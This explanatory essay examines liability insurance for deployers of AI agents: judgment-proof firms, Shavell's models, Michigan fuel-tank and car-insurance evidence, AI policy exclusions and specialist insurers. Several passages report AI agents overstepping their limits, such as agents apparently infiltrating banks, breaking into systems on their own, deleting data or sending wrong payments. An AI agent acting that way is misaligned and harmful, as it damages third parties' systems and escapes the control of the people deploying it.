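Sellers (2026) examined 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, and also found that the deployers who buy insurance through brokers "barely register" in the data. Only some of the likely reasons for this suggest that deployers are doing little harm.

Many of the largest lawsuits concern how companies built their models. For example, authors sued Anthropic over its use of their books, and Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) describes the resulting $1.5 billion settlement as the largest in copyright history. Deepfakes, the other subject in Sellers's headline, often come from fraudsters or harassers who do no business with an insurance broker.

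Deployers' failures are also easy to miss. Incident databases rely heavily on press coverage, and companies seldom report their own mistakes. In a study by Allmendinger and colleagues, the companies involved reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. When a company does make an insurance claim, the insurer may record it as a cyber, product or crime loss, and Allianz notes that AI's role can be hard to identify.

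Failures that become public often don't reach a published court decision. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compared recorded AI incidents with US federal court opinions. Safety problems, failures and limitations of AI systems made up 26% of the incidents but had no clear counterpart in the opinions. Many disputes settle or go to arbitration or state courts, so some of these failures may have led to claims that don't appear in federal opinions.

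Deployers may be missing from lawsuit data because they cannot pay damages. Lawyers who work for a share of the damages have little reason to sue a company with $12,000 in the bank, and they may sue a wealthier company further up the supply chain instead. A low number of lawsuits against small deployers could therefore mean either that they rarely cause serious harm or that lawyers expect to recover too little money from them.

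This may be changing. EconoTimes' *J.S. Held Adds 42 AI Disputes as Scrutiny Extends to Corporate Oversight* (2026) reports that the consulting firm J.S. Held was tracking 468 AI disputes, 115 of them filed in the first nine months of 2026, and that lawsuits increasingly concerned how organizations use AI and oversee its effects. Counts vary because trackers include different cases. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* cites more than 700 US lawsuits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025, while Trout and colleagues found 173 for 2023 to 2025 in a university database.

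### How a company can make itself judgment-proof

Some deployers are poor, but a company can also arrange its affairs so that victims have little to collect. In *The Death of Liability* (1996), the law professor Lynn LoPucki argued that American businesses could increasingly do this at low cost, partly because computers had made it easier to manage a business split among several legal owners.

A company can put risky work in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a cab alleged that the defendant had divided his taxi fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this alone did not make him personally liable. An AI business could keep its software, brand and customer contracts in a parent company, while a subsidiary runs the agents and pays its profits to the parent as license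 fees.

Borrowing has a similar effect. A company that pledges its assets to a bank puts the bank ahead of accident victims, and if it then pays the borrowed money to shareholders, little is left for the victims. Che and Spier later modeled this kind of borrowing as a deliberate strategy. Even without borrowing, a company can pay out its profits each year instead of building up reserves.

Large companies can also hire smaller ones to do the dangerous work, much as oil companies have sold aging wells to financially weaker firms. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. A retailer could hire a small agency to run its AI purchasing agents and require the agency to cover any losses. That promise is worth only as much as the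 agency can pay, although a court might still hold the retailer liable.

LoPucki's critics doubted that judgment-proofing was common or sensible. James J. White (1998), in *Corporate Judgment Proofing*, found little sign of it in the accounts of public companies. Steven Schwarcz (1999), in *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing*, argued that a company selling assets to outsiders at a fair price receives money that victims can claim instead, so it gains nothing and pays the costs of the sale. LoPucki answered that the company can pass the money on to its shareholders.

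American courts can recover money that a company paid to its owners if the payment left it insolvent or with unreasonably little capital for its business. This works best when the company already owed a large debt at the time of the payment. If its AI agent had not yet caused any harm, the owners can argue that the company kept enough money for the risks it knew about.

LoPucki's prediction has held up poorly for large companies, many of which still keep substantial assets within reach of a lawsuit. But White's evidence has little bearing on small private firms, and most AI deployers would need much less restructuring than a manufacturer. A company that rents its computing power and subscribes to its models has few assets to move, so its owners need only form a new company and keep little cash in it.

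### What else keeps deployers careful

Having to pay damages is only one reason for deployers to be careful, and for many it may not be the main one. *RealHarm* (2025), a review of publicly reported failures of language model applications, found that the main harm to the deployer was reputational in almost 90% of cases and direct financial loss in only two cases. A review of public incidents will find a lot of bad publicity, but a small firm that depends on a few clients has good reason to fear it.

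Business customers can also demand safeguards before they sign a contract. A hospital might require a start-up to carry insurance, restrict its agent's permissions and submit to an audit. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) argues that for many businesses an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. This pressure probably matters less among the smallest firms. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research group, found that demand for AI insurance was strongest among medium-to-large companies.

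Reputation and contracts protect customers much more than they protect outsiders. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that market pressure usefully adds to liability when a product harms its buyers or the risks are small, but is insufficient for catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders.

Founders who expect to become rich stand to lose future profits as well as their company's current assets, but they may underestimate the chance of losing them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes overconfidence as common in young industries with many venture-backed start-ups. The paper is about developers of the most advanced models, but a founder selling an agent service could easily have the same bias.

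Criminal law can deter people who have no money, because a prison sentence doesn't depend on their assets. *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Arizona has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over AI agents' apparent infiltration of banks. But prosecutors usually have to prove a guilty state of mind. The main American hacking statute covers people who intentionally access a computer without permission, so it fits a deployer who orders a break-in much better than one whose agent breaks in on its own. *Autonomous AI hacks Raise Thorny Questions of Legal Accountability* (Tucker, 2026) discusses this problem.

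Some evidence suggests that businesses do hold back. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had intentionally slowed their adoption of AI because of possible errors and malfunctions. They also cite a survey in which only one in five businesses had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Neither result shows how much of this caution comes from liability.

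Many deployers are large enough to pay for the accidents their agents are likely to cause. Banks, airlines and big retailers may run far more agents than all the thinly capitalized start-ups combined. If so, most agent activity would come from deployers that can pay, even if most deployers can't. Incident databases don't record what a deployer could pay, so they can't show whether this is the case. The least restrained deployers are probably small firms and individuals whose agents can damage strangers' systems and who have no large customer checking their work.

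## Compulsory liability insurance

Judgment-proof deployers have little reason to buy liability insurance, but a law can make it a condition of the activity, as American states do for drivers and some businesses, such as hazardous-waste carriers. Shavell illustrates the effect with someone who has $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million in harm. Without insurance, this person expects to lose $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, due whether or not an accident happens. The person pays in advance for losses that victims would otherwise bear if the person went bankrupt.

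Insurance can also strengthen the incentive to take care. Reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves an uninsured person only $100, but it lowers an insured person's premium by $500 if the insurer notices the improvement.

### How much cover changes a deployer's choice

In the worked example, a small firm with $200,000 runs an AI agent that could cause $5 million in harm. Suppose the law requires it to have a minimum amount available for victims. Under the usual form of this rule, which Shavell analyzes, a business can count its own assets toward the minimum and needs insurance only for the rest. The table gives the firm's average yearly cost for safeguards, premiums and its own losses, assuming the insurer checks the safeguards and charges only the expected cost of claims.

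| Amount required | Cost with no safeguards | Cost with basic safeguards | Cost with full safeguards | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $4,000 | $3,000 | $20,400 | Basic |
| $1 million | $20,000 | $11,000 | $22,000 | Basic |
| $2.5 million | $50,000 | $26,000 | $25,000 | Full |
| $5 million | $100,000 | $51,000 | $30,000 | Full |

A $1 million requirement nearly quadruples the firm's costs without changing its safeguards, but it stops the firm from running agents that earn between $3,000 and $11,000 a year, all of which cost society more than they earn. At $2.5 million, the firm switches to full safeguards, because spending another $19,000 on them saves $20,000 in premiums and expected losses. The threshold for switching is $2.375 million, which is also the amount of assets that would make full safeguards worthwhile for an uninsured deployer, so cover priced according to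 risk has the same effect as wealth on the firm's choice of safeguards.

At $5 million, the firm's costs match society's, so it also makes the right decision about whether to run the agent. A requirement above the possible harm would make the firm spend too much on care.

### When the insurer cannot see the safeguards

These results depend on the insurer knowing which safeguards the firm uses. An insurer that can't tell must charge every similar firm the same premium, so being careful doesn't lower a firm's premium. The firm with $200,000 then keeps basic safeguards at every level in the table. With a $5 million requirement, it would face costs of $51,000 and switch off an agent that earns $40,000, even though that agent would be worth running with full safeguards.

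For some deployers, compulsory insurance weakens the incentive to take care. Without insurance, a deployer with $105,000 would find basic safeguards barely worthwhile, since they cost $1,000 and reduce its expected loss by $1,050. Suppose the law requires $1 million and the insurer can't observe care. After paying a premium of about $18,000, the deployer has only $87,000 left. Basic safeguards would now reduce its expected loss by only $870, so it drops them, and the chance of an accident doubles to 2%. Shavell calls this premium-related moral hazard. It occurs even though an accident would bankrupt the deployer with or without insurance.

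Ordinary moral hazard affects deployers with more money. A deployer with $3 million would choose full safeguards without insurance. If the law made it buy a $5 million policy regardless of its assets, an accident would cost it nothing, and it would have no financial reason to keep safeguards that the insurer couldn't check. Letting it count its own assets toward the $5 million avoids most of this problem, because it would buy only about $2 million of cover and still have nearly all its own money at stake.

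Shavell concludes that when insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement is better than the best minimum-asset rule. When they can't, either may be better, because an asset rule keeps the poorest injurers out of the activity without weakening the incentives of the rest. In theory, even a ban on liability insurance could make some people more careful, since those who dislike risk might otherwise buy cover and take less care. Many legal systems already forbid insurance against criminal fines.

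An insurer could probably check some of an AI deployer's safeguards fairly easily, such as an agent's permissions, its spending limits and whether backups exist. It would be much harder to check whether employees read an agent's actions before approving them.

### Deployers that cannot afford the premium

Even a perfectly priced policy can shut out a deployer whose agent is worth running. With a $5 million coverage requirement, full safeguards and the premium cost up to $30,000 upfront. The median small business in the JPMorgan Chase Institute's study held about $12,100 in cash, so it could not pay that amount, even for an agent that would earn $40,000 over the year. With a $1 million requirement, it could just afford the $11,000 for basic safeguards and the premium. In this example, the coverage requirement that a typical small business could afford to meet is too low to make it improve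 its safeguards.

Because of this trade-off, Shavell finds that the best requirement may be lower than the possible harm. He thinks the problem is smaller for firms than for individuals, because firms can borrow against their expected earnings. Paying the premium monthly would also help. But a start-up with no revenue may struggle to borrow, and real premiums also have to cover the insurer's expenses and profit, which Shavell's model leaves out.

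Shavell also argues that these requirements tend to be undesirable when a firm's accidents harm only its own customers, who can consider the danger before buying. The case for a mandate is therefore stronger for agents that can damage outsiders' systems.

### Michigan's fuel tanks

Some of the most detailed evidence that insurance pricing can prevent accidents comes from gas stations. US federal rules issued in 1988 require owners of underground fuel tanks to have $1 million available to cover damage from a leak. Many stations are small businesses, and a serious leak can cost more than the station's future profits are worth. Private insurance was scarce and expensive at the time, so Michigan, Illinois and Indiana created state funds to pay for leaks. Fuel taxes provided most of the money, and owners paid an annual fee, typically about $100 per tank, regardless of the tank's age or condition.

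By the mid-1990s, claims had made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims. From July 1995, tank owners there had to obtain private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records of about 236,000 tanks.

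Private insurers charged much more for dangerous tanks. One large insurer's base price ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Some insurers refused to cover old steel tanks. Replacing three 25-year-old tanks a year early saved a station about $3,300 in premiums, while bringing the expense forward cost it roughly $2,700. Owners covered by a state fund saved nothing on their fees by replacing a tank.

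| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because stations were closing and federal rules were phasing in better tanks. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up.

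The share of sites in operation fell by almost the same amount in both states, so Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois did not come from losing more stations. About half of it came from sites that stayed open throughout. Those in Michigan cut their number of tanks by 16%, while the number in Illinois barely changed. The number of tanks more than 20 years old stayed level at the Michigan sites but rose by 31% at the Illinois sites. The other half came from sites that eventually closed, which had been leakier in Michigan than in Illinois and closed faster after 1995. Yin and colleagues had no direct records of owners' spending on maintenance or equipment, so they inferred greater care from the leaks and the ages of the tanks.

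The study's main weakness is that only one state changed its policy. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. Owners may also have hurried to report old leaks before the fund closed, which would make the earlier years look worse. North Carolina's environment department expected such a rush of claims if it closed its own fund (North Carolina DENR, 2005). Yin and colleagues left 1995 out of their comparison, but Michigan's fund had been in financial trouble since 1992, so some owners may have reported old leaks before 1995. Owners with private insurance might also have hidden more leaks to avoid higher premiums. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely, because failing to report a suspected leak carried a penalty of $11,000 a day and inspectors checked for leaks whenever an owner removed a tank.

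The study also compares two kinds of insurance. Michigan's owners switched from flat-priced to risk-priced insurance, whereas a mandate for AI deployers would mostly affect businesses with no suitable insurance. An uninsured deployer already has its own assets at stake, while an owner in a state fund had little to lose from a leak beyond a deductible and some lost business. Insuring AI deployers could therefore improve safety less than Michigan's switch did, even if insurers priced the risk equally well.

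Michigan later went back to a public fund. Michigan Legislature's *Underground Storage Tanks* (2015) describes a law, effective December 2014, that created a new fund financed by a fee on fuel. An owner must pay the first $50,000 of each claim, or $15,000 if it has fewer than eight tanks and pays $500 a year for each. A member of a state advisory board wrote in Corp! Magazine's *Michigan Underground Storage Tank Cleanup Fund Signed Into Law* that the lack of a fund was partly to blame for about 8,500 leaking sites that remained open. Insurers were generally unwilling to take on old contamination, so that backlog is consistent with the finding that private insurance prevented new leaks. The episode suggests that a policy can succeed at prevention and still lose political support over compensation.

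### Compulsory car insurance

Evidence from car insurance is less encouraging. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) studies American states from 1970 to 1998, a period in which most of them made liability insurance compulsory. The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. The paper estimates that each one-point reduction increased traffic deaths by about 2%. It attributes the increase to people who bought insurance only to comply with the law and then drove less carefully.

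That is a very large effect. If the newly insured drivers had previously been as dangerous as average, they would have had to become three times as dangerous to raise total deaths by that much. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that uninsured drivers may have been riskier to begin with, which would reduce the required change. The estimate also relies on using the timing of the laws to isolate drivers who bought insurance because of them. Their direct tests of whether the laws changed the number of deaths gave mixed results, and the simplest comparisons were too imprecise to show an effect in either direction. One possible reason is that people who remained uninsured drove more carefully once driving without insurance was illegal.

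*On the Road Again* found that higher state minimums for insurance cover were associated with higher death rates between 1982 and 2006. This fits the moral hazard explanation, although states that raised their minimums may have differed in other ways.

The contrast with fuel tanks is roughly what Shavell's theory predicts. An insurer can learn a tank's age and material from a form, but in the years these studies cover, auto insurers couldn't observe how someone drove. They could raise the premium after an accident or a speeding ticket, but those are weaker and later signals. An insurer that priced AI agents mainly on a deployer's revenue and past claims would have the same difficulty.

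### Can insurers act as regulators?

Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers make their customers safer. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012; condensed in the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that an insurer has a stronger motive than a government agency to find out what prevents losses, because it keeps the money from every loss it prevents after selling a policy. It can also offer a discount for a safeguard instead of requiring it, so businesses that can install the safeguard cheaply will do so, while others can pay the higher premium.

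Insurers also give advice and conduct research. Ben-Shahar and Logue describe pollution insurers that send engineers to inspect landfills, and car insurers that jointly fund an institute to test how well vehicles withstand crashes. The insurance industry also wrote many of the standards that later became fire codes. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite evidence that basing workers' compensation premiums partly on an employer's injury record made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. This difference by size is a bad sign for AI deployers, because a small firm whose agent has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year will usually have a clean record however careless it is, and an insurer can learn very little from its claims history.

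Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that most of what insurers do only limits the carelessness that insurance itself encourages. Deductibles, inspections and exclusions seldom make customers safer than they would be without insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists some of the failures that critics point to, such as insurers underpricing policies to win customers, failing to cooperate with each other, and encouraging policyholders to tick boxes or hide information. Research is also hard to profit from, because once an insurer adds a question about a useful safeguard to its application form, competitors can copy it.

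This criticism has less force for judgment-proof deployers than for wealthy ones. A large bank has strong reasons to be careful before it buys any insurance, and an insurer may struggle to strengthen them. A firm that has $200,000 and could cause a $5 million accident takes much less care to begin with, so even a fairly crude insurer might improve on it by refusing to cover an agent without backups.

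Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for insuring AI agents, and Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw on it in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). Attackers change their methods, so past claims are a poor guide to future ones, and many insurers rely on questionnaires that customers fill in themselves. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2022), an earlier article by Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods, describes how lawyers often direct the investigation after a breach and discourage written findings, so that people suing the company can't obtain them. This also keeps insurers from learning what went wrong. A deployer whose agent had destroyed a customer's data would have the same reason to avoid a frank written account.

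Cyber insurers have had some success in requiring safeguards. After heavy losses from ransomware around 2020, many began to require multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity in addition to a password. This safeguard was well understood, and insurers could ask about it in a single question. However, the requirement came only after years of losses, and such a slow response would do more harm if AI agents caused rare but very large accidents.

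*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* tries to settle the dispute by asking when each side is right. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, but the company did not fund the research. Trout argues that insurance can make people act more safely only where something else, such as a lack of assets, has led them to take too little care. Whether it succeeds depends on the policyholders, the type of risk, the insurers and how they compete. Trout thinks insurance is most promising for catastrophic accidents that harm third parties.

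Trout's preferred mandate would cover catastrophic risks from a few leading AI developers through one specialized insurer, ideally owned by the developers together. Such an insurer could afford to study each customer closely and would keep the benefit of its research. Trout rejects a "broad, shallow and permissive" mandate, and a requirement for all AI deployers could easily become one. It would cover many small businesses that use agents in different ways, and political pressure to keep premiums affordable would push down the required amount of coverage. Competing insurers would have little reason to spend several thousand dollars inspecting a customer that paid $5,000 a year.

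### Insurance compared with safety rules

Governments can also require safeguards directly and punish businesses that lack them before anyone is hurt. Shavell compared this approach with liability in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Safety rules have the advantage when businesses can't pay for the harm they cause or are likely to escape a lawsuit. Liability has the advantage when businesses understand their risks better than regulators do, and it is often cheaper to run because courts act only after an accident. Shavell concluded that many activities need both.

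A thinly capitalized AI deployer can't pay for a large accident, which favors rules, but regulators may know little about how it uses its agents, which favors liability. Compulsory insurance is a compromise that relies on insurers knowing more than regulators. Shavell's 2005 model explicitly assumes that the state cannot observe care even when insurers can. If regulators could see as much as insurers, they could simply order the firm in the worked example to adopt full safeguards.

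Even then, insurance would have the advantage of discouraging firms from running agents that cost society more than they earn. A firm that obeyed an order to adopt full safeguards would face an average cost of $20,400 a year, so it would still run an agent that earned $25,000 but cost society $30,000. A $5 million insurance requirement would make the firm bear the full $30,000, so it would switch the agent off. Premiums can also rise with each additional agent, whereas a rule about safeguards usually doesn't limit how many a business runs.

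Rules are also hard to enforce against small firms. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue that neither fines nor rules made owners of fuel tanks careful enough. Fines after a leak had little effect on small firms that could escape them through bankruptcy, and firms ignored rules about managing their tanks because agencies couldn't afford to monitor everyone. It is easier to check that a firm has insurance than that it has adopted good safety practices.

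Enforcement of safety rules can be weak. In 2003, North Carolina's inspectors found violations at 45% of the commercial tank sites they visited, and they inspected each site about once every five years on average. But insurance requirements need enforcement too. North Carolina DENR reports that Florida found many owners who had let their policies lapse. Two insurers also told the department that they monitored how well states enforced their safety rules, because they expected fewer claims where enforcement was strong, so they were partly relying on government inspectors to keep their customers careful.

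The fuel tank study also shows safety rules and insurance working together. Among sites still in operation, the leak rate fell by 22% in Illinois, where the state fund gave owners little reason to improve but federal rules required leak detection and corrosion protection. It fell by 34% in Michigan, which had private insurance in addition to the same federal rules. Some of the decline in both states came from leaky sites closing, so these figures aren't a precise measure of the rules' effect.

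A similar combination for AI agents could require safeguards that are cheap and easy to verify, such as backups and payment limits, and leave insurers to price the risks that vary between deployers. Either approach requires someone to know who is running an agent. States can check drivers' insurance when they register their cars, and Cohen and Dehejia found that doing so reduced the share of uninsured drivers by another 1.7 percentage points. Even so, estimates for 1997 put that share as high as 30% in Colorado and South Carolina. There is no comparable point at which to check the insurance of someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs an agent at home. A start-up that sells an agent service to hospitals would be much easier to check, because its customers could ask for proof of insurance before signing a contract.

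## Whether AI agents can be insured

A hospital can ask a start-up for proof of insurance only if an insurer will cover the start-up's agents. For a mandate to make deployers more careful, insurers would also have to charge lower premiums to deployers with better safeguards and offer coverage limits close to the harm an agent could cause. As of late 2026, a few specialist insurers sell policies for AI agents, while many larger ones are preparing to exclude AI from the ordinary policies businesses already hold.

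### AI exclusions in ordinary policies

Many business policies neither explicitly include nor exclude AI, a situation insurers call silent cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that silent cover accounts for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. Some deployers therefore have insurance for their agents that they didn't ask for, and their insurers never priced the risk.

Since January 1, 2026, American insurers have had a standard form, CG 40 47, for excluding generative AI from general liability policies, which cover injuries to outsiders and damage to their property. The Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, publishes the form, which removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and a group of other harms that includes defamation. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by Big I, a trade association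 of insurance agents, reproduces the form's definition of generative AI. The definition applies to any trained system that can create content or responses, including code, so nearly every agent built on a language model would meet it.

The form is optional, and some insurers have written broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley's wording bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Allen, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, objects that a plaintiff's lawyer could deprive a defendant of cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint.

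According to Allen, more than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. Filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG also filed, but says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Allen cites a report that state regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, whereas Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that just over 41% were approved and fewer than 1% were rejected. The lower approval figure probably reflects many filings that were still pending.

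Neither figure measures how many policies now contain an exclusion. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that insurers were still deciding which policies to change. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions as spreading through general liability policies and through errors and omissions policies, which cover mistakes in professional services.

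The standard form matters less to a deployer whose agent might delete data or send wrong payments, because insurers began excluding electronic data and cyber losses from general liability policies in the 2000s. That deployer probably depends on a cyber or errors and omissions policy instead. BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026), a Reuters report, names MSIG, QBE and Beazley among the insurers reviewing their cyber wording for agents. These insurers have to settle whether an agent that breaks into a system counts as an attacker, and who is liable for what it does. Allen adds that a policy defining a "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover an agent's actions at all. In July 2026, Verisk confirmed that it was working on exclusions for AI agents.

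A mandate would therefore have to explicitly require coverage for harm done by agents, or a deployer could comply by buying a policy that excludes that harm. One of Allen's four proposals would have state insurance regulators and federal agencies jointly recommend how broad exclusions should be, map what businesses can no longer insure, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London imposed a similar rule for cyber risks from 2019.

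Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worry is exaggerated. According to Allen, they argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a separate market will develop, as one did for cyber risks. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature. A slow start would be a bigger problem for an insurance mandate than for ordinary businesses, which can wait. A mandate would need insurers ready to sell coverage on the day it took effect.

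### What specialist insurers sell

Allen describes several products designed for AI:

| Seller | What the policy covers | Limits and restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model that performs below an agreed level | Insurer and customer agree on the measure beforehand |
| Armilla AI | Errors, underperformance and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Losses from AI agents | Up to $50 million; requires certification and quarterly outside tests |
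| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | Aimed at mid-sized and large companies |
| AXA XL | Corrupted training data, misuse of others' data and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own models |

Established insurers have also begun adding AI to existing products. CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines in June 2026. TianPan.co's *Nobody Will Underwrite Your Agent* (2026) links to a March announcement by Munich Re's HSB of AI liability insurance for small businesses. This insurance is closer to what a thinly capitalized deployer would need, although an announcement doesn't show how many such businesses can buy it or what it excludes.

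Allen considers limits of $25 million to $50 million too low. They are too low for a model provider such as OpenAI, which reportedly has about $300 million of cover and faces claims in the billions. But a $50 million limit would cover most failures that a small deployer is likely to cause, including the loss of ten clients' data in the earlier comparison of deployers. A small deployer is more likely to have trouble qualifying for cover and affording it. Nearly all small deployers use another company's model, and Allen says most of the specialist market doesn't serve such businesses.

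Prices for this cover are mostly private, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives typical premiums for technology errors and omissions policies as 0.3% to 3% of the limit. At those rates, $5 million of cover for the firm in the worked example would cost $15,000 to $150,000 a year, while the expected cost of claims with full safeguards is only $10,000. The firm's agent earns $40,000 and full safeguards cost $20,000, so the firm could afford a premium of at most $20,000, or 0.4% of the limit. Even a careful deployer would need a price near the bottom of the range to keep running an agent that earns more than the combined cost of its safeguards and expected claims.

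### Too little loss data

Insurers usually set premiums from past claims, and they have few claims involving AI agents. A 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market found that most answers about AI rested on opinion, because insurers collected little information about how their customers used it. Allen also points to losses ranging from about C$800 at Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. But an insurer covering a scheduling agent doesn't need to price a dispute over training data, so that range exaggerates the problem.

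Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that every new risk starts without claims data, and that AI is unusually cheap to test. An insurer can hire people to try to make an agent fail, which it could hardly do with a nuclear reactor. Yet nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while a government report estimated one per 20,000 years. Trout works for AIUC, which has an interest in showing that insurers can price AI.

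Tests show how often an agent fails, but the size of the loss depends on what the deployer has connected it to. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses from records of the agent's behavior and information about where it works and how exposed the customers are. This method works best for frequent, small errors. An insurer would still have few large accidents to check its estimates against.

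Allen's first proposal is a national database of AI incidents, modeled on the system through which American pilots report near misses. Companies could report anonymously, and Congress could require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Its supporters, who disagree about much else, include Trout and colleagues and two leading skeptics of insurers as regulators, Schwarcz and Wolff. Illinois already requires reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but only from developers of the most advanced models, so its law would not cover most of what an insurer needs to know about deployers' mistakes.

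### Models that keep changing

Even good claims data can go out of date quickly. A bookkeeping company's claims from last year may reflect the errors of a model it no longer uses, and a new model may fix those errors but introduce others.

Trout proposes testing and monitoring agents throughout the policy. Cyber insurers once relied on long annual questionnaires, but now scan many customers' systems continuously. AIUC requires new tests every quarter, but an agent's underlying model might change every month. An insurer could rely more on safeguards outside the model, such as backups and payment limits, which work in much the same way whichever model the agent uses.

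Trout also argues that crude premiums are better than none. An insurer that knows only a deployer's size, industry and number of agents can still charge more when there are more agents, which discourages excessive use. But, as in the worked example, a premium that ignores safeguards gives the deployer no reason to add them.

### One fault, many claims

Suppose an insurer sells $5 million policies to 1,000 deployers, each with a 0.2% annual chance of an accident that uses up the whole limit. The insurer expects two claims a year, costing $10 million in total. If the accidents are independent, a year with more than eight claims should occur less than once in 4,000 years, so $40 million is almost always enough. If all the deployers use the same model and a fault makes them fail together once every 500 years, the average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer needs $5 billion in the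 year the fault occurs.

Insurers normally handle large losses by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains why this works better for hurricanes than for AI models. A hurricane is an outside event whose strength reinsurers can measure, whereas a faulty model update can affect every insurer whose customers use that model, with no external trigger and no obvious scale of severity. Spreading policies across countries doesn't help much if businesses in all of them use the same few models.

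This difference from cyber risk is smaller than Allen suggests. The NotPetya malware attack of 2017 cost about $10 billion worldwide, according to Trout, and a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike cost tens of billions in 2024. Cyber insurance remained profitable, partly because most policies have low limits or exclude some catastrophes. AI insurers could survive the same way, but a deployer's victims would then have the least protection in the accidents that hurt the most people.

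The 1,000 deployers are also unlikely to fail in exactly the same way. A model that starts deleting files does much less damage to a business with backups and restricted permissions. An insurer that required both from every customer would receive fewer claims from a single shared fault, as well as from isolated mistakes.

For the remaining risk, Allen proposes federal cover above a layer funded by the industry. Trout and colleagues suggest that private insurers could cover roughly the first $500 million and an industry pool the next tens of billions. Their report argues that insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030, but only if they coordinate on data, standards and catastrophe models. Allen would wait for better loss data before setting up the federal layer, because Congress couldn't sensibly size it without knowing which losses private insurers can't cover.

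### Disputes over what caused the loss

When an agent causes harm, the deployer may blame the company that built the system, and that company may say the deployer gave the agent too much access. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, expects such disputes to extend to which policy should pay. The evidence may not settle these disputes. Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, says agents leave a thin audit trail and don't always behave the same way twice, so repeating the task may not reproduce the error.

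Better logs would help by recording each command, the permissions in force and whether a person approved the action. These records are often enough to show that a deployer ignored a safeguard, but they may not show why the model issued the command. That explanation matters most when an insurer wants to recover its payment from the model provider. Even a successful claim might recover little, because standard contracts often cap the provider's liability at one year's fees.

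The law can keep these disputes from delaying the victim's payment. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer of a self-driving car pay the injured person first and lets it claim against the manufacturer afterward. A similar rule for AI agents would put the cost of investigating on an insurer, which handles many such cases, instead of on a supplier that has just lost its records. Insurers would add that cost to their premiums.

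### Seeing an agent's safeguards

Allen considers insurers' lack of information about their customers the most fundamental obstacle. AXA XL's decision to exclude businesses that use other companies' models is consistent with this, since those businesses often can't explain those models' weaknesses.

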